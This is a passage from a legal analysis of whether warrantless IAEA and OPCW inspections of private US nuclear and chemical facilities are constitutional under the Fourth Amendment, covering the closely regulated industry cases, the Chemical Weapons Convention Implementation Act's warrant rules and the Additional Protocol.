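A common explanation of these cases is that a company consents to inspections when it takes a license. Shipley wrote that *Colonnade* and *Biswell* in effect held such businesses to "a type of constructive consent". Constructive consent means that the law treats the company as having agreed, whether or not it did.

The U.S. Supreme Court mostly reasoned instead that the owner of a closely regulated business has less reason to expect privacy. In *Biswell*, it wrote that a properly limited inspection is lawful because of "the authority of a valid statute", whether or not the owner agrees. The pawnshop operator's license mattered because the government sent license holders an updated compilation of the rules every year, so he knew that inspectors might come and what they could examine. Justice Douglas, in dissent, thought that consent was the right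 test and that the operator had not given it, because he had only yielded to a claim of legal authority.

In *Barlow's*, the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed as "fictional" the idea that a company consents to searches merely by doing business across state lines, but it also said that a person who enters a closely regulated trade in effect consents to its restrictions. Justice Stewart relied on the latter statement when he dissented in *Dewey*. He pointed out that some quarry owners had been in business before Congress regulated them and could hardly have agreed to rules that did not exist. The majority upheld the inspections anyway, which is difficult to reconcile with a theory of consent. By *Burger*, the Court was describing the warrant exception entirely in terms of a reduced expectation of privacy.

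Whether the warrant exception rests on consent or on reduced privacy matters for Part 75. Westinghouse had been making fuel in South Carolina for more than ten years when the NRC adopted the rule, so it could not have agreed to IAEA inspectors when it first took its license. That timing matters much less if the exception rests on reduced privacy, but the government then has more to prove. If consent alone were enough, the government could attach an inspection clause to any license, and the company's acceptance would settle the matter. Under *Burger*, the license is only evidence that the industry is closely regulated, and the inspection rules must still meet the three conditions.

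*Junking the Fourth Amendment*, a comment on *Burger* and a related case, rejects both notice and implied consent as adequate grounds for giving up the warrant. Stewart worried in *Dewey* that Congress could call any industry dangerous, regulate it heavily, and then send in inspectors without warrants. The three conditions set out in *Burger* only partly address this concern, since the Court found all of them met in that same case.

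### How a nuclear licensee would fare

Nuclear licensees almost certainly count as closely regulated, because their business requires licenses and detailed accounts and carries criminal penalties. NRC rules reproduced by FindLaw also require fuel plants to provide an office for the agency's resident inspectors, who must have "immediate unfettered access" to the site.

At least one federal court has ruled on whether the NRC needs a warrant to inspect a licensee. The NRC's *In the Matter of Radiation Technology, Inc.* (1979) concerned a New Jersey company that irradiated industrial materials under an NRC license. In March 1977, the NRC ordered the company to pay $4,800 for violating its license and safety rules. A hearing officer upheld seven of the nine charges and reduced the total to $3,300 (NRC 1979). When the dispute reached federal court, the company challenged the inspections. According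 to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter (1982), the judge held that the NRC had needed no warrant, because "the commercial utilization of nuclear materials is a pervasively regulated industry".

That ruling helps the NRC, but it does not settle the question for the IAEA. The inspectors were American safety officials, and the company's license was for byproduct material, not the uranium and plutonium that the IAEA tracks. The court was also deciding whether the company owed penalties, not whether it could keep inspectors out. No reported decision appears to involve a nuclear licensee that turned away the IAEA.

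A court hearing such a case would probably accept that the government has a substantial interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The company could still question whether inspecting its own plant serves that interest, because IAEA inspections in the United States are mainly meant to persuade other countries to accept them. The Supreme Court's cases, by contrast, dealt with the domestic problems of mine accidents, stolen cars and illegal guns. A judge seems unlikely to call the diplomatic interest insubstantial, but the company could argue that it is.

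The government's case is weakest on necessity. In *Biswell*, *Dewey* and *Burger*, the government needed surprise. The IAEA usually announces its visits, in some cases about a week ahead, which would often leave time to get an administrative warrant. The NRC would have to argue that delay would cause harm, because a company could contest a warrant while its inventory changed, and the United States might fail to meet its obligations under the safeguards agreement. But the majority in *Barlow's* was not persuaded by general predictions of delay.

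Part 75 is strongest as a substitute for a warrant, at least for routine inspections. The company learns from the NRC's written notice, the facility attachment and the dated authorizations who may come, when, and to which parts of the plant. Burger had nothing so specific. A special inspection is harder to defend, because the NRC, not a judge, decides whether inspectors may go beyond the places in the attachment.

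A company could also object that an agency, not Congress, set these limits, and that Congress wrote the underlying powers for a domestic regulator. It could cite *Biswell*, where the U.S. Supreme Court upheld searches that a statute specifically authorized. The NRC could answer with *Dewey*, where the Court considered the regulations together with the statute when deciding whether mine owners had enough notice.

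The inspectors' nationality would be a new issue. The majority in *Burger* saw no constitutional significance in the use of police officers instead of civilian officials, which suggests that the limits on an inspection matter more than who carries it out. Because IAEA inspectors enter with the NRC's authorization and normally with an NRC escort, a court would probably treat the visit as an act of the US government and apply the Fourth Amendment to it.

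None of this would allow the NRC to enter by force. *Colonnade* suggests that officials may not force their way in when Congress has provided only a penalty, and Part 75 relies on penalties, orders and injunctions. If a company kept refusing entry, the NRC would probably have to ask a judge for an injunction, as the Labor Department did with Dewey. A dispute under the license model can therefore also end up in court, but by then the company is already breaking a rule and risks a fine or the loss of its license.

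### Early scholarship on arms control inspectors

Lawyers had begun to consider international inspectors in American plants before any of these decisions. In 1958 the legal scholar Louis Henkin published *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law*, apparently the first study of the subject. According to *Henkin*, a review of the book by Stein (1961), Henkin concluded that the Constitution would permit most of the inspections an arms control treaty was likely to need, but that entering a private home without a warrant might require a constitutional amendment.

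Henkin advised that the international body should hold the US government responsible, and that the government should regulate its own citizens. The NRC later organized Part 75 roughly this way. Henkin also expected Congress to set up controls like those on existing regulated industries, no more burdensome than the rules on "narcotics, or liquor, or firearms, or filled milk" (skimmed milk with added vegetable fat). The Supreme Court later created its exception to the warrant requirement in cases about two of these industries, liquor and firearms.

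By 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union had just signed a treaty eliminating an entire class of nuclear arms, with more intrusive verification than any earlier agreement. In *Arms Control Inspection*, Koplow (1988) argued that the Fourth Amendment limits what American negotiators can promise. The government could carry out many of the procedures under discussion, but some would require a warrant of some kind, and others would be unconstitutional in any form. Koplow therefore wanted the United States to use the Fourth Amendment as a guide in future negotiations. A government that promised too much would have to break its promise or violate its citizens' rights.

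Edward Tanzman argued for the more permissive view the same year, in an article on the constitutionality of arms control inspections without warrants. The Court's decisions give this view some support. A treaty that required regular visits to declared plants in a heavily regulated industry would look much like the mine safety law in *Dewey*, and the Court had just held in *Burger* that an industry could count as closely regulated without a long history of regulation. The argument is much weaker for a treaty that lets another country choose any site it suspects, because many of those sites would belong to companies more like Barlow's plumbing firm than a uranium plant, and their owners would have had no reason to expect an inspector.

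The two views differed little in practice. A Defense Nuclear Agency (1991) report on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention, which Tanzman co-wrote, warned of "unprecedented legal difficulties" at American facilities. It concluded that federal legislation could make most of the inspections constitutional, but the United States might want to change its negotiating position on some of them. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons Inspection Regime* (1996) approved the government's plan for chemical plants, which relied on consent or a warrant except in emergencies.

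## 1992 to 1999: the Chemical Weapons Convention and the choice of warrants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, obliged the United States to let OPCW inspectors into privately owned chemical plants. Many made everyday goods such as dyes, ink and pesticides, whose ingredients can also go into weapons. Their owners held environmental permits but no federal operating license comparable to a nuclear reactor's.

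The treaty lists the most important chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and their close chemical relatives. Schedule 2 contains key ingredients of those agents that also have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that are further removed from weapons or that industry uses widely. Companies declare what they make, and inspectors check the declarations during routine inspections. A 1991 draft exempted Schedule 3 plants from these inspections, but the final treaty covered them, along with plants that make certain unlisted organic chemicals.

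Challenge inspections can take place at any site in the country, declared or not. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the law professor Ronald Rotunda cited an estimate that 50,000 American industrial sites might reasonably face such an inspection, and pointed out that a garage or a bedroom could too.

### The proposal to license chemicals

The government's advisers considered copying the nuclear approach. *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton 1992), the Defense Nuclear Agency study that Edward Tanzman co-wrote, examined a federal license to possess scheduled chemicals. Every license holder would have agreed in advance to warrantless inspections.

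Courts had allowed some bargains of this kind. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a contractor gave up its claim to keep its accounts private when it agreed to government inspection of them in exchange for government business. A federal appeals court later let the government issue seabed exploration permits on condition that companies hand over the data they gathered. But in *Parks v. Watson* (1983), the same appeals court ruled that a city could not require a developer to surrender geothermal wells in order to buy unrelated city land, because a condition must have a rational connection to the benefit.

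A license to hold the ingredients of chemical weapons would probably meet that test, since the inspections would serve the same purpose as the license. But Stockton called the outcome of a court challenge "by no means certain". An exhaustive search had found no case about a federal licensing scheme designed to make a whole class of private businesses waive their Fourth Amendment rights. The scheme would also have cost the government and the industry considerably more than the alternatives.

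The study instead recommended a statute that would make chemical plants a closely regulated industry, with a national registry and routine inspections without warrants. The statute itself would have had to create the heavy regulation that justified these inspections, because existing law did not go that far. Chemical companies had to follow many environmental and safety rules, but so did other businesses, and the few court decisions on chemical plants had not placed them in the closely regulated category.

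Stockton was reluctant to rely on warrants because a judge might refuse one and put the United States in breach of the treaty. As a fallback, the study suggested a very simple warrant, which a judge would issue once the government proved the plant was on the list of declared sites. Congress eventually chose a longer version of this warrant.

In section 102 of the 1998 Act, according to the U.S. Code, Congress also barred the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right "as a condition for receiving any benefit from the United States" if the purpose relates to the Convention. The section also covers government contracts, and the U.S. Code's *Protection of constitutional rights of contractors* (2001) repeats the ban in procurement law. It is debatable whether a license counts as a "benefit", but a chemical license that required consent to OPCW inspections would at least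 invite a challenge under this section. Because the ban applies only to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Act that implements it, it does not affect Part 75 and would not stop Congress from attaching inspection duties to a license in another industry.

### Objections under the Fourth and Fifth Amendments

The treaty's opponents did not think a new statute could solve the problem. In April 1997, as the Senate prepared to vote, the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Citizens’ Letter on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* quoted Robert Bork, a former federal judge. He objected that a foreign government could demand an inspection of an American plant without the grounds that a search warrant requires, and that the United States would have to enforce the inspection even if the owner opposed it.

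Rotunda made the longer argument in a 1998 article, published before Congress passed the implementing law. Under the treaty, inspectors choose what to examine, read whatever records they consider relevant, and decide when to use more intrusive methods. No neutral judge reviews the choice of site. Rotunda compared this with the general warrants of the colonial period, which let British customs officers search merchants' premises at will. Rotunda considered the treaty's inspections even more clearly unconstitutional than the workplace inspections the Supreme Court rejected in *Barlow's*, which had at least been limited to business premises and reasonable hours.

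Rotunda argued that the exception for closely regulated industries did not apply to a soap maker or a private garage, because neither is closely regulated. The treaty also gave private owners none of the protections that had led the Court to uphold the mine safety law in *Dewey*.

Rotunda went too far in citing *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) as a Supreme Court holding that Dow Chemical was not closely regulated. The Court ruled that environmental officials could observe a 2,000-acre Dow plant from the air, while saying that Dow had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its buildings. As Stockton noted, the government had not claimed that Dow was closely regulated, and the Court did not decide the question.

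Rotunda also argued that the treaty's loopholes weakened its constitutional position. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for state office to pass a drug test, partly because a candidate could choose the test date and abstain beforehand. The treaty lets inspectors examine vehicles leaving a challenged site but exempts personal passenger cars, so a violator could drive chemical weapons out in the trunk. The comparison is clever but loose, because Georgia had little evidence of a drug problem among its candidates, while Rotunda's article describes a religious cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

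The Fifth Amendment objection concerned trade secrets. If the government admits foreign inspectors and one of them steals a valuable process, the owner may have lost property to a public use and be entitled to compensation. Rotunda wanted Congress to set up a claims procedure, and argued that the US government should bear the cost if the inspector ignored an American subpoena, because it had let the inspector in. Congress accepted at least the principle of liability. The Act contains a section on the civil liability of the United States, starting with claims for the taking of property.

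Compensation cannot settle a Fourth Amendment claim as it can a claim over taken property. Some supporters of the treaty, including Tanzman, wanted to bar courts from issuing injunctions against inspections, so that owners could only sue for damages. Rotunda replied that the government may take property if it pays for it, but that payment does not entitle it to conduct an unreasonable search.

### Yoo and the Appointments Clause

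John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, raised a different objection before a Senate subcommittee. He argued that even a reasonable search would be unlawful if the wrong person ordered it or carried it out. His testimony, which the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997) reproduces, dealt with an early implementing bill from May 1996.

Under the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, the President nominates senior "Officers of the United States" and the Senate confirms them, while Congress may let the President, the courts or the heads of departments appoint junior ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the clause covers any appointee who exercises "significant authority" under federal law. Courts and an Attorney General had already applied the clause to people with modest powers, including tax inspectors and army chaplains.

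Yoo argued that an OPCW inspector has no right to enter an American factory unless federal law grants one. If it does, the inspector who searches the factory and the official in The Hague who selected it are both exercising federal authority. Yoo concluded that neither may do so, because neither was appointed under American law. The rule reflected a concern about accountability, since voters can remove the politicians who supervise the police but have no such control over the OPCW.

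A defender of the treaty could answer that *Buckley* concerns appointees, and that OPCW staff hold no American office and receive no American salary. The inspectors also cannot force entry, arrest anyone or impose a penalty. Yoo would presumably reply that the inspectors' position outside the government makes matters worse, because they are doing the government's work.

Yoo offered several remedies. American officials could handle the samples and documents while the OPCW team watched and advised, or the President or the Secretary of Commerce could appoint the inspectors as US officers, since the Constitution does not require officers to be citizens. A federal judge could approve the choice of site by issuing a warrant, provided the judge was free to refuse. If Congress decided that warrants were unnecessary, the Secretary of Commerce could review each request against criteria in the statute.

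The 1998 Act adopted some of this. A judge must approve any inspection the owner opposes, and the US National Authority must authorize every inspection, but OPCW inspectors still conduct them. If Yoo was right about who may conduct a search, the objection still holds, and it would also apply to IAEA inspectors in nuclear plants.

### The Justice Department's answer

Richard Shiffrin, a deputy assistant attorney general at the Justice Department, defended the treaty before the same subcommittee on September 10, 1996. His testimony, published as *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), relied mainly on consent. The chemical industry supported the treaty, so the administration expected most owners to agree to inspections.

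If the owner of a declared plant refused an inspection, the government would seek an administrative warrant. Shiffrin thought it would get one easily, because the OPCW selects plants by neutral criteria and companies know in advance that they may be inspected. The testimony also described the chemical industry as subject to "pervasive governmental regulation" under four environmental laws. This was a more generous reading than Stockton's, but the plan did not depend on it because administrative warrants are also available for ordinary businesses.

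Shiffrin expected the same procedure to work for a challenge inspection of a declared plant. A criminal search warrant might be required only for an undeclared site whose owner refused entry, and only if the government could not get an administrative warrant. In an emergency, the government might act without any warrant.

The government might still lack probable cause for a challenge inspection of an undeclared site. For that case, Shiffrin cited paragraph 41 of Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, which lets a government take its constitutional obligations into account. If the Fourth Amendment prevented an inspection, Shiffrin said, the United States would "remain in full compliance" with the treaty.

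Rotunda found the Convention's paragraph on constitutional limits troubling. It covers only one kind of access in challenge inspections, which could imply that constitutional limits do not count elsewhere. A government may not use it to conceal a violation, but inspectors cannot tell whether the government is concealing something unless they inspect. The owner of the inspected site cannot invoke the paragraph, because only the government can.

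The last of these points matters little in practice, because an American owner can rely on the Fourth Amendment itself in an American court. The other two are stronger. Paragraph 41 still requires a government to try to settle the other country's concern by other means, so Shiffrin's promise of "full compliance" holds only if the United States does so. The paragraph also provides no excuse in routine inspections. If a judge refused a warrant for one, the United States could be in the position Stockton had warned about.

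### What the Senate required in 1997

The Senate approved the treaty on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26, and attached 28 conditions that it declared binding on the President. The next day, Clinton promised to implement them in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

Condition 28 of the resolution of the U.S. Senate (1997) required the President to certify, before the United States formally joined the treaty, that the government would obtain a warrant to search a site whenever its owner withheld consent. A routine inspection of a declared plant would require an administrative warrant, and every challenge inspection a criminal search warrant with probable cause. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, written by an opponent of the treaty, the administration was compelled to accept this language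 as a compromise with Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms.

Several other conditions also affected inspections:

- Condition 12 stated that nothing in the treaty requires or authorizes action that the US Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States".
- Condition 16 dealt with stolen business secrets. If an OPCW employee willfully disclosed an American company's confidential information and caused it a loss, the OPCW had 270 days to waive that person's immunity from legal action. Otherwise the United States would withhold half of its annual contribution until the OPCW waived the immunity or the company was satisfactorily compensated.
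- Condition 18 required the President to certify that no sample taken in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory.
- Condition 21 supported letting a Defense Department agency help companies prepare for inspections, if the owner agreed.

The treaty forbids reservations to its articles, meaning statements by which a country exempts itself from part of a treaty. It also forbids any reservation to its annexes that conflicts with the treaty's purpose. The U.S. Senate insisted in Condition 1 that it had a constitutional right to make reservations anyway, and in Condition 17 it told American negotiators not to accept such a ban again. Rotunda thought the treaty's wording did not allow the Senate's terms, even where the Constitution required them.

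The warrant condition does not necessarily conflict with the treaty. Paragraph 41 allows for constitutional limits in challenge inspections, and a warrant for a routine inspection does no harm if a judge issues it quickly. The ban on sending samples abroad is harder to defend this way, because the Fourth Amendment does not require it.

### Notice and the request for consent

The Senate took up an implementing bill in 1997 (Congressional Record, *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997*), but the final version did not become law until October 21, 1998, about eighteen months after the United States joined the treaty.

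An inspection under the Act begins with written notice, which officials may post prominently at the plant if they cannot reach anyone. Notice of a routine inspection has a six-hour deadline. For a challenge inspection, the National Authority decides when to give notice, and it must pass on the evidence or reasons that the accusing country supplied. Each inspection needs its own notice, but the team may enter repeatedly without further notice during the period it covers.

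The government must next ask for consent. Under the U.S. Code, it can ask the owner or the "operator, occupant, or agent in charge", so a plant manager can agree on the company's behalf. A facility agreement, which the United States and the OPCW negotiate for an individual plant, may set out different procedures. Shiffrin had expected these agreements to encourage consent, because a company would know in detail what the inspectors would do.

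A company can refuse an inspection without giving a reason. The government may then apply to a federal magistrate judge for a warrant, and normally only the government takes part in the proceedings. The owner has no right to appear and argue that the inspection is unjustified.

The license model can give a company more chance to object before an inspection than the warrant model does. If a nuclear licensee turns inspectors away and the NRC asks for an injunction, the licensee can oppose it in court before the inspectors enter. Rotunda made a similar point about the mine owner in *Dewey*, whose right to a hearing offered more protection than an ordinary warrant would have.

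### The administrative warrant for a routine inspection

The judge "shall promptly issue" an administrative warrant if the government submits an affidavit, a written statement under oath, that shows eight things. The U.S. Code lists them as follows:

1. The Chemical Weapons Convention is in force for the United States.
2. The site has to report data under the Act and is subject to routine inspection under the treaty.
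3. The inspection has the right purpose for that kind of plant. At a private Schedule 1 site, inspectors check that the plant makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that the declared quantities are correct and suit their declared purpose, and that nobody has diverted any. At a Schedule 2 site, they check activities against both the treaty and the company's declarations. At other plants, they check only whether activities match the declarations.
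4. The affidavit identifies the items, documents and areas that the inspectors will search or seize.
5. The inspection falls within the annual limits. A site that handles Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or unlisted organic chemicals must not already have had more than one routine inspection that calendar year. For Schedule 3 and unlisted organic chemicals, the inspection must also not take the number of routine inspections in the United States above 20 for the year.
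6. The OPCW selected the site by the treaty's procedures. For Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites, this means weighing the risk that the chemicals and the plant pose. For the rest, it means random selection, for example by computer, with weight given to geographical spread and to what the OPCW knows about the declared sites.
7. The affidavit gives the earliest start and the latest finish.
8. The inspection will not last longer than the treaty allows, unless the owner or manager agrees.

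The warrant must repeat all of this and name the international inspectors and their American escorts, if the government knows who they are.

Under the limit for each site, a judge can order a second inspection of a plant in the same year but not a third, because a plant that has had one inspection has not had "more than 1". This agrees with Shiffrin's testimony that no declared plant outside Schedule 1 would face more than two routine inspections a year. The national cap of 20 is less clear. It protects only Schedule 3 plants and makers of unlisted organic chemicals, but the text refers to all routine inspections in the country, so on a literal reading visits to Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 plants also count toward the 20.

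Suppose that in October the OPCW's computer picks a Schedule 3 plant in Ohio and the owner refuses entry. The plant had a routine inspection in March, and the country has had 19 routine inspections that year. The government can truthfully swear that the site has had no more than one inspection and that this one would bring the national total to 20. If the other items are in order, the judge must issue the warrant. In November, the government could not get a warrant for another Schedule 3 plant, because that inspection would be the 21st.

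A judge can verify most of these items from documents. The exception is item 6, because the OPCW makes the selection in The Hague and the judge learns about it from information that the OPCW gave the US government. The Act tries to deal with this by requiring the government to give the judge all appropriate information from the OPCW, along with any other information the government has on whether the choice was reasonable. A judge would probably have trouble detecting a biased selection, but could easily stop an inspection of a plant that was never required to report, or a third visit in one year.

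These details largely meet the complaint that the treaty gave inspectors unlimited discretion. They also explain why the procedure needs so much preparation. Congress had to decide which chemicals and quantities companies must declare before a judge could ask whether a plant had to report.

### The criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection

For a challenge inspection, the Act follows Condition 28 and requires a criminal search warrant if the owner refuses. The warrant must describe the place and the things that the inspectors may search or seize, including data, equipment, computers and samples. It must also name the inspectors and state the latest time the inspection may end.

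The government must give the judge the accusing country's evidence or reasons, but an accusation alone would not necessarily amount to probable cause. The result is considerably stricter than what Shiffrin described two years earlier:

| If the owner refuses | Justice Department, 1996 | 1998 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection of a declared plant | Administrative warrant | Administrative warrant |
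| Challenge inspection of a declared plant | Administrative warrant | Criminal search warrant |
| Challenge inspection of an undeclared site | Administrative warrant if available, otherwise criminal search warrant | Criminal search warrant |

The change matters most for declared plants. Under the 1996 plan, a country that suspected a declared American pesticide factory could have relied on the same neutral grounds that support a routine visit, but under the Act an American judge has to find its suspicions persuasive. The section on warrants also omits the emergency exception that Shiffrin had mentioned several times.

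Stockton had foreseen that probable cause for a warrant would be hard to show. The best evidence of a secret weapons program often comes from spies or intercepted messages, and a foreign government may drop its request for an inspection rather than reveal such sources to an American court. Challenge inspections, the treaty's most ambitious kind, may therefore be the hardest to carry out at an unwilling American company.

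The constitutional argument for the stricter rule is that a challenge inspection starts from an accusation and may lead to a prosecution, which makes it more like a police search than a fire inspection. But courts had allowed administrative warrants for some inspections that began with a specific suspicion, as long as the agency had a plausible basis for it. Stockton's study had recommended such warrants for undeclared sites. The Senate therefore probably demanded more than the Fourth Amendment required, at least for declared plants.

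### When refusal becomes an offense

Section 6726 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to "willfully" refuse entry or to disrupt, delay or impede an inspection "authorized by this chapter". This can be reconciled with the owner's right to refuse for no reason if an inspection that the owner opposes is not authorized until a judge issues the warrant. On this reading, a manager has a right under the Act to turn the team away before the warrant is issued, but would break the law by doing so afterward.

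A company's consent makes an inspection lawful, so a company that lets the inspectors in and then hides records or blocks a corridor is impeding a lawful inspection. The Act has no rule for a company that openly withdraws its consent halfway through. The cautious course for the government would be to stop and apply for a warrant.

In June 1999, an executive order authorized the Secretary of Commerce to obtain and execute some of these warrants, which made the department that deals with American business responsible for taking unwilling companies to court.

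### Limits on what inspectors may see and take

Once inside, inspectors may examine anything on the premises that relates to the plant's compliance with the treaty, including records, processes, controls and vehicles, unless a warrant or facility agreement sets other terms. The U.S. Code then excludes several kinds of information:

- financial, pricing, sales and marketing data, except data on shipments;
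- personnel, research and patent data;
- records that the company keeps to comply with environmental or workplace safety rules.

It also puts people, vehicles entering the site and personal cars leaving it off limits.

All of these exclusions apply "unless required by the Convention", which weakens them. The treaty lets inspectors read records that they consider relevant, so an inspector could argue that a research notebook showing how a plant makes a Schedule 2 chemical falls within the exception. The company would have a good argument for withholding its salary lists but a much weaker one for withholding records of its chemistry. The Act does not specify who settles such a dispute during the visit. In practice, it would first be handled by the American escorts, whose job includes helping the company deal with the inspectors.

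The National Authority can require a company to provide samples, but the company decides whether its own staff, the inspectors or someone else present will take them. At the Senate's insistence, no sample may leave the country for analysis. This protects trade secrets, since a competitor could learn a good deal from a few grams of an unfinished product. But inspectors who doubt an American laboratory's result can only turn to another laboratory in the United States.

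The President can object to individual inspectors, and no court may review the decision. The Act requires the President to give great weight to a reasonable belief that a person has been involved in terrorism, has committed what would be a felony under US law, or would endanger the country's security or "economic well-being". Rotunda explained that under the treaty a government may reject names when the OPCW first proposes its list of inspectors, but may not remove someone from a team after receiving notice of that team's inspection.

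### The President's power to refuse an inspection

Section 6727 of the U.S. Code allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the President determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The only other qualification is that the refusal be consistent with "the objective of eliminating chemical weapons". The power covers routine and challenge inspections, and private plants as well as military bases. The section does not require the President to give reasons or offer the inspectors another way to answer their question.

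The objection is that the United States never obtained this power from the treaty's other members. Article IX obliges a country facing a challenge inspection to provide access. The country may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, and paragraph 41 allows it to protect national security through managed access, for example by covering equipment or switching off computer screens. These provisions let a government limit what inspectors see but not cancel the inspection. A country that wanted a wider exception would normally make a reservation, which the treaty forbids.

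Rotunda, writing before the Act passed, stated the general rule that a member that enacts legislation contrary to the treaty violates international law. On that view, the United States broke the treaty by adopting section 6727, whether or not a President ever used it. On a narrower view, the section only permits a refusal, so the breach would come when a President turned inspectors away. Under either view, an American court would uphold the President's refusal, because a later act of Congress prevails over an earlier treaty in domestic law.

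The nuclear agreement avoids this problem because the IAEA accepted its national security exclusion from the start. Congress wrote a similar exclusion for chemical inspections into domestic law after the negotiations were over. Section 6727 also differs from the warrant requirement, which protects the owner, because it lets the President keep inspectors out of a private plant even if the owner is willing to let them in.

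## 1998 to 2009: one agency, two legal routes under the Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA member countries learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program, some of it very close to sites that IAEA inspectors were visiting. The inspectors had been checking only what Iraq declared. As the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recounted in *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in response in 1997. Countries that adopt it must declare much more of their nuclear industry and grant inspectors "complementary access" to check that the declarations are correct and complete.

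The United States signed its Additional Protocol in June 1998, for much the same diplomatic and commercial reasons that had led it to accept safeguards. The Senate gave its consent in March 2004, Congress passed an implementing law in December 2006, and the Protocol entered into force in January 2009.

Before 2006, IAEA inspectors entered private nuclear plants under the NRC's licensing rules. That year, Congress gave owners the right to refuse complementary access, the additional visits provided for in the Protocol, just as it had given chemical companies a right to refuse inspections in 1998. This right extended to NRC licensees, but in 2008 the NRC told them that they "shall allow" the visits.

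### Mines, factories and laboratories

The Protocol covers uranium and thorium mines and the plants that concentrate their ore. It also covers laboratories that do research on the nuclear fuel cycle and factories that make centrifuge parts, reactor control rods, nuclear-grade graphite or the zirconium tubes that hold reactor fuel. Such a laboratory or factory may hold no nuclear material and so need no NRC license. At plants the IAEA has already selected for safeguards, inspectors may ask to see any building on the site, including those where nobody handles uranium.

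The Congressional Budget Office, whose estimate the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed, estimated that about 245 US sites were already open to IAEA inspection and that the Protocol could raise the total to about 1,775. The roughly 1,530 new sites included 1,000 abandoned uranium mines, which the IAEA would probably never visit, and 500 commercial sites. The Commerce Department would be responsible for both groups. The NRC expected only 30 more of its own licensees to become eligible, so license conditions alone would have covered about 2 percent of the new sites.

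Congress could have required a license to make zirconium tubes, much like the license to hold scheduled chemicals considered in Stockton's study. Instead, it based inspections on consent and warrants, which work for any business, whether or not a federal agency already regulates it.

### What the United States promised the IAEA

The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice of complementary access and visit during working hours. If its inspectors are already at a selected plant for an ordinary inspection or to check its design, they can ask to see another part of the site at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

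The Protocol bars the IAEA from verifying declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors may visit selected places at mines and on the sites of nuclear plants to check that nobody is hiding nuclear material or activities. They may visit a component factory or a research laboratory only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and they must normally give the government a chance to explain it first.

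The American obligation also varies with the type of location. The United States must provide access to mines and to the sites of nuclear plants, with no alternative. For factories and most laboratories, it must provide access or, if it cannot, make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA by other means. If a factory owner refused entry and a judge denied a warrant, the government could offer documents or a meeting instead and perhaps still meet its obligation.

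All of this is subject to a national security exclusion, which the IAEA accepted as part of the agreement. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible for the US nuclear weapons complex, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States could invoke the exclusion "unilaterally and without explanation", but that it was "not a national inconvenience exemption". The Defense Department planned to exclude all of its own facilities.

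### Managed access

Often the government will want to let inspectors in but keep them from seeing something. The Protocol allows this through managed access. The NRC's regulations define managed access as procedures that protect sensitive information, or meet safety and security requirements, while letting the IAEA accomplish the purpose of its visit.

Every country with an Additional Protocol may use managed access to protect trade secrets, to withhold information that could help someone build a weapon, or to keep people safe. The United States has an additional right to use it for activities of direct national security significance. For that purpose, it and the IAEA agreed on a list of possible measures:

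- removing sensitive papers from offices;
- covering equipment, displays or stored items;
- logging off computers and turning off data displays;
- limiting instruments and environmental samples to the purpose of the visit;
- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to part of a site.

The Senate committee described this list as illustrative, so American officials can devise other measures.

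The choice of measures depends on what the inspectors need to establish. If they want to know whether a workshop makes centrifuge parts, for example, the company could cover the control screen of an unrelated machine without affecting the answer, but covering every machine would prevent them from finding out. The extra American right covers only national security, so a company with commercial secrets has no more protection than its competitors in other countries with the same Protocol, as a Commerce Department official told the committee.

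An NRC licensee must explain any need for managed access when it files information about its site, so that the government knows what to protect before a request for access arrives. This matters most at places outside the selected nuclear plants, because they have no facility attachment specifying where inspectors will go.

### The consent and warrant procedure of 2006

When the Senate approved the Protocol in 2004, it attached two conditions and eight understandings, fewer than the 28 conditions it had put on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The warrant requirement came instead from the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act, which Congress passed as the second half of a law on nuclear trade with India.

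The Act, codified in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, closely follows the chemical weapons statute. It likewise requires US government authorization and written notice to the owner, which must go out as soon as possible after the IAEA's request. Congress also kept the ban on environmental and workplace safety officials at private sites and extended it to mine safety officials, presumably because the Protocol covers mines.

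The list of excluded information is nearly the same too, with a similar qualification ("unless required by the Additional Protocol"). Excluding research data looks odd in a law that opens research laboratories to inspection. One plausible reading is that inspectors may look around a laboratory to confirm what kind of work it does, but have a weak claim to its unpublished results.

Before entering, an official must "seek or have the consent" of the owner or person in charge. If the owner refuses, which again needs no reason, the government can apply to a federal judge for an administrative warrant. Under the U.S. Code, the judge must promptly issue it if the government's affidavit shows that the Protocol is in force and covers the location, that the visit has a permitted purpose and scope, what the inspectors will search or seize, and when they will come. The affidavit must also show that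 the location was selected on one of two grounds:

1. Specific evidence gives probable cause to believe that information the regulations require about a location is wrong or incomplete, and that the place to be visited contains evidence of the violation.
2. The selection followed "a reasonable general administrative plan based upon specific neutral criteria".

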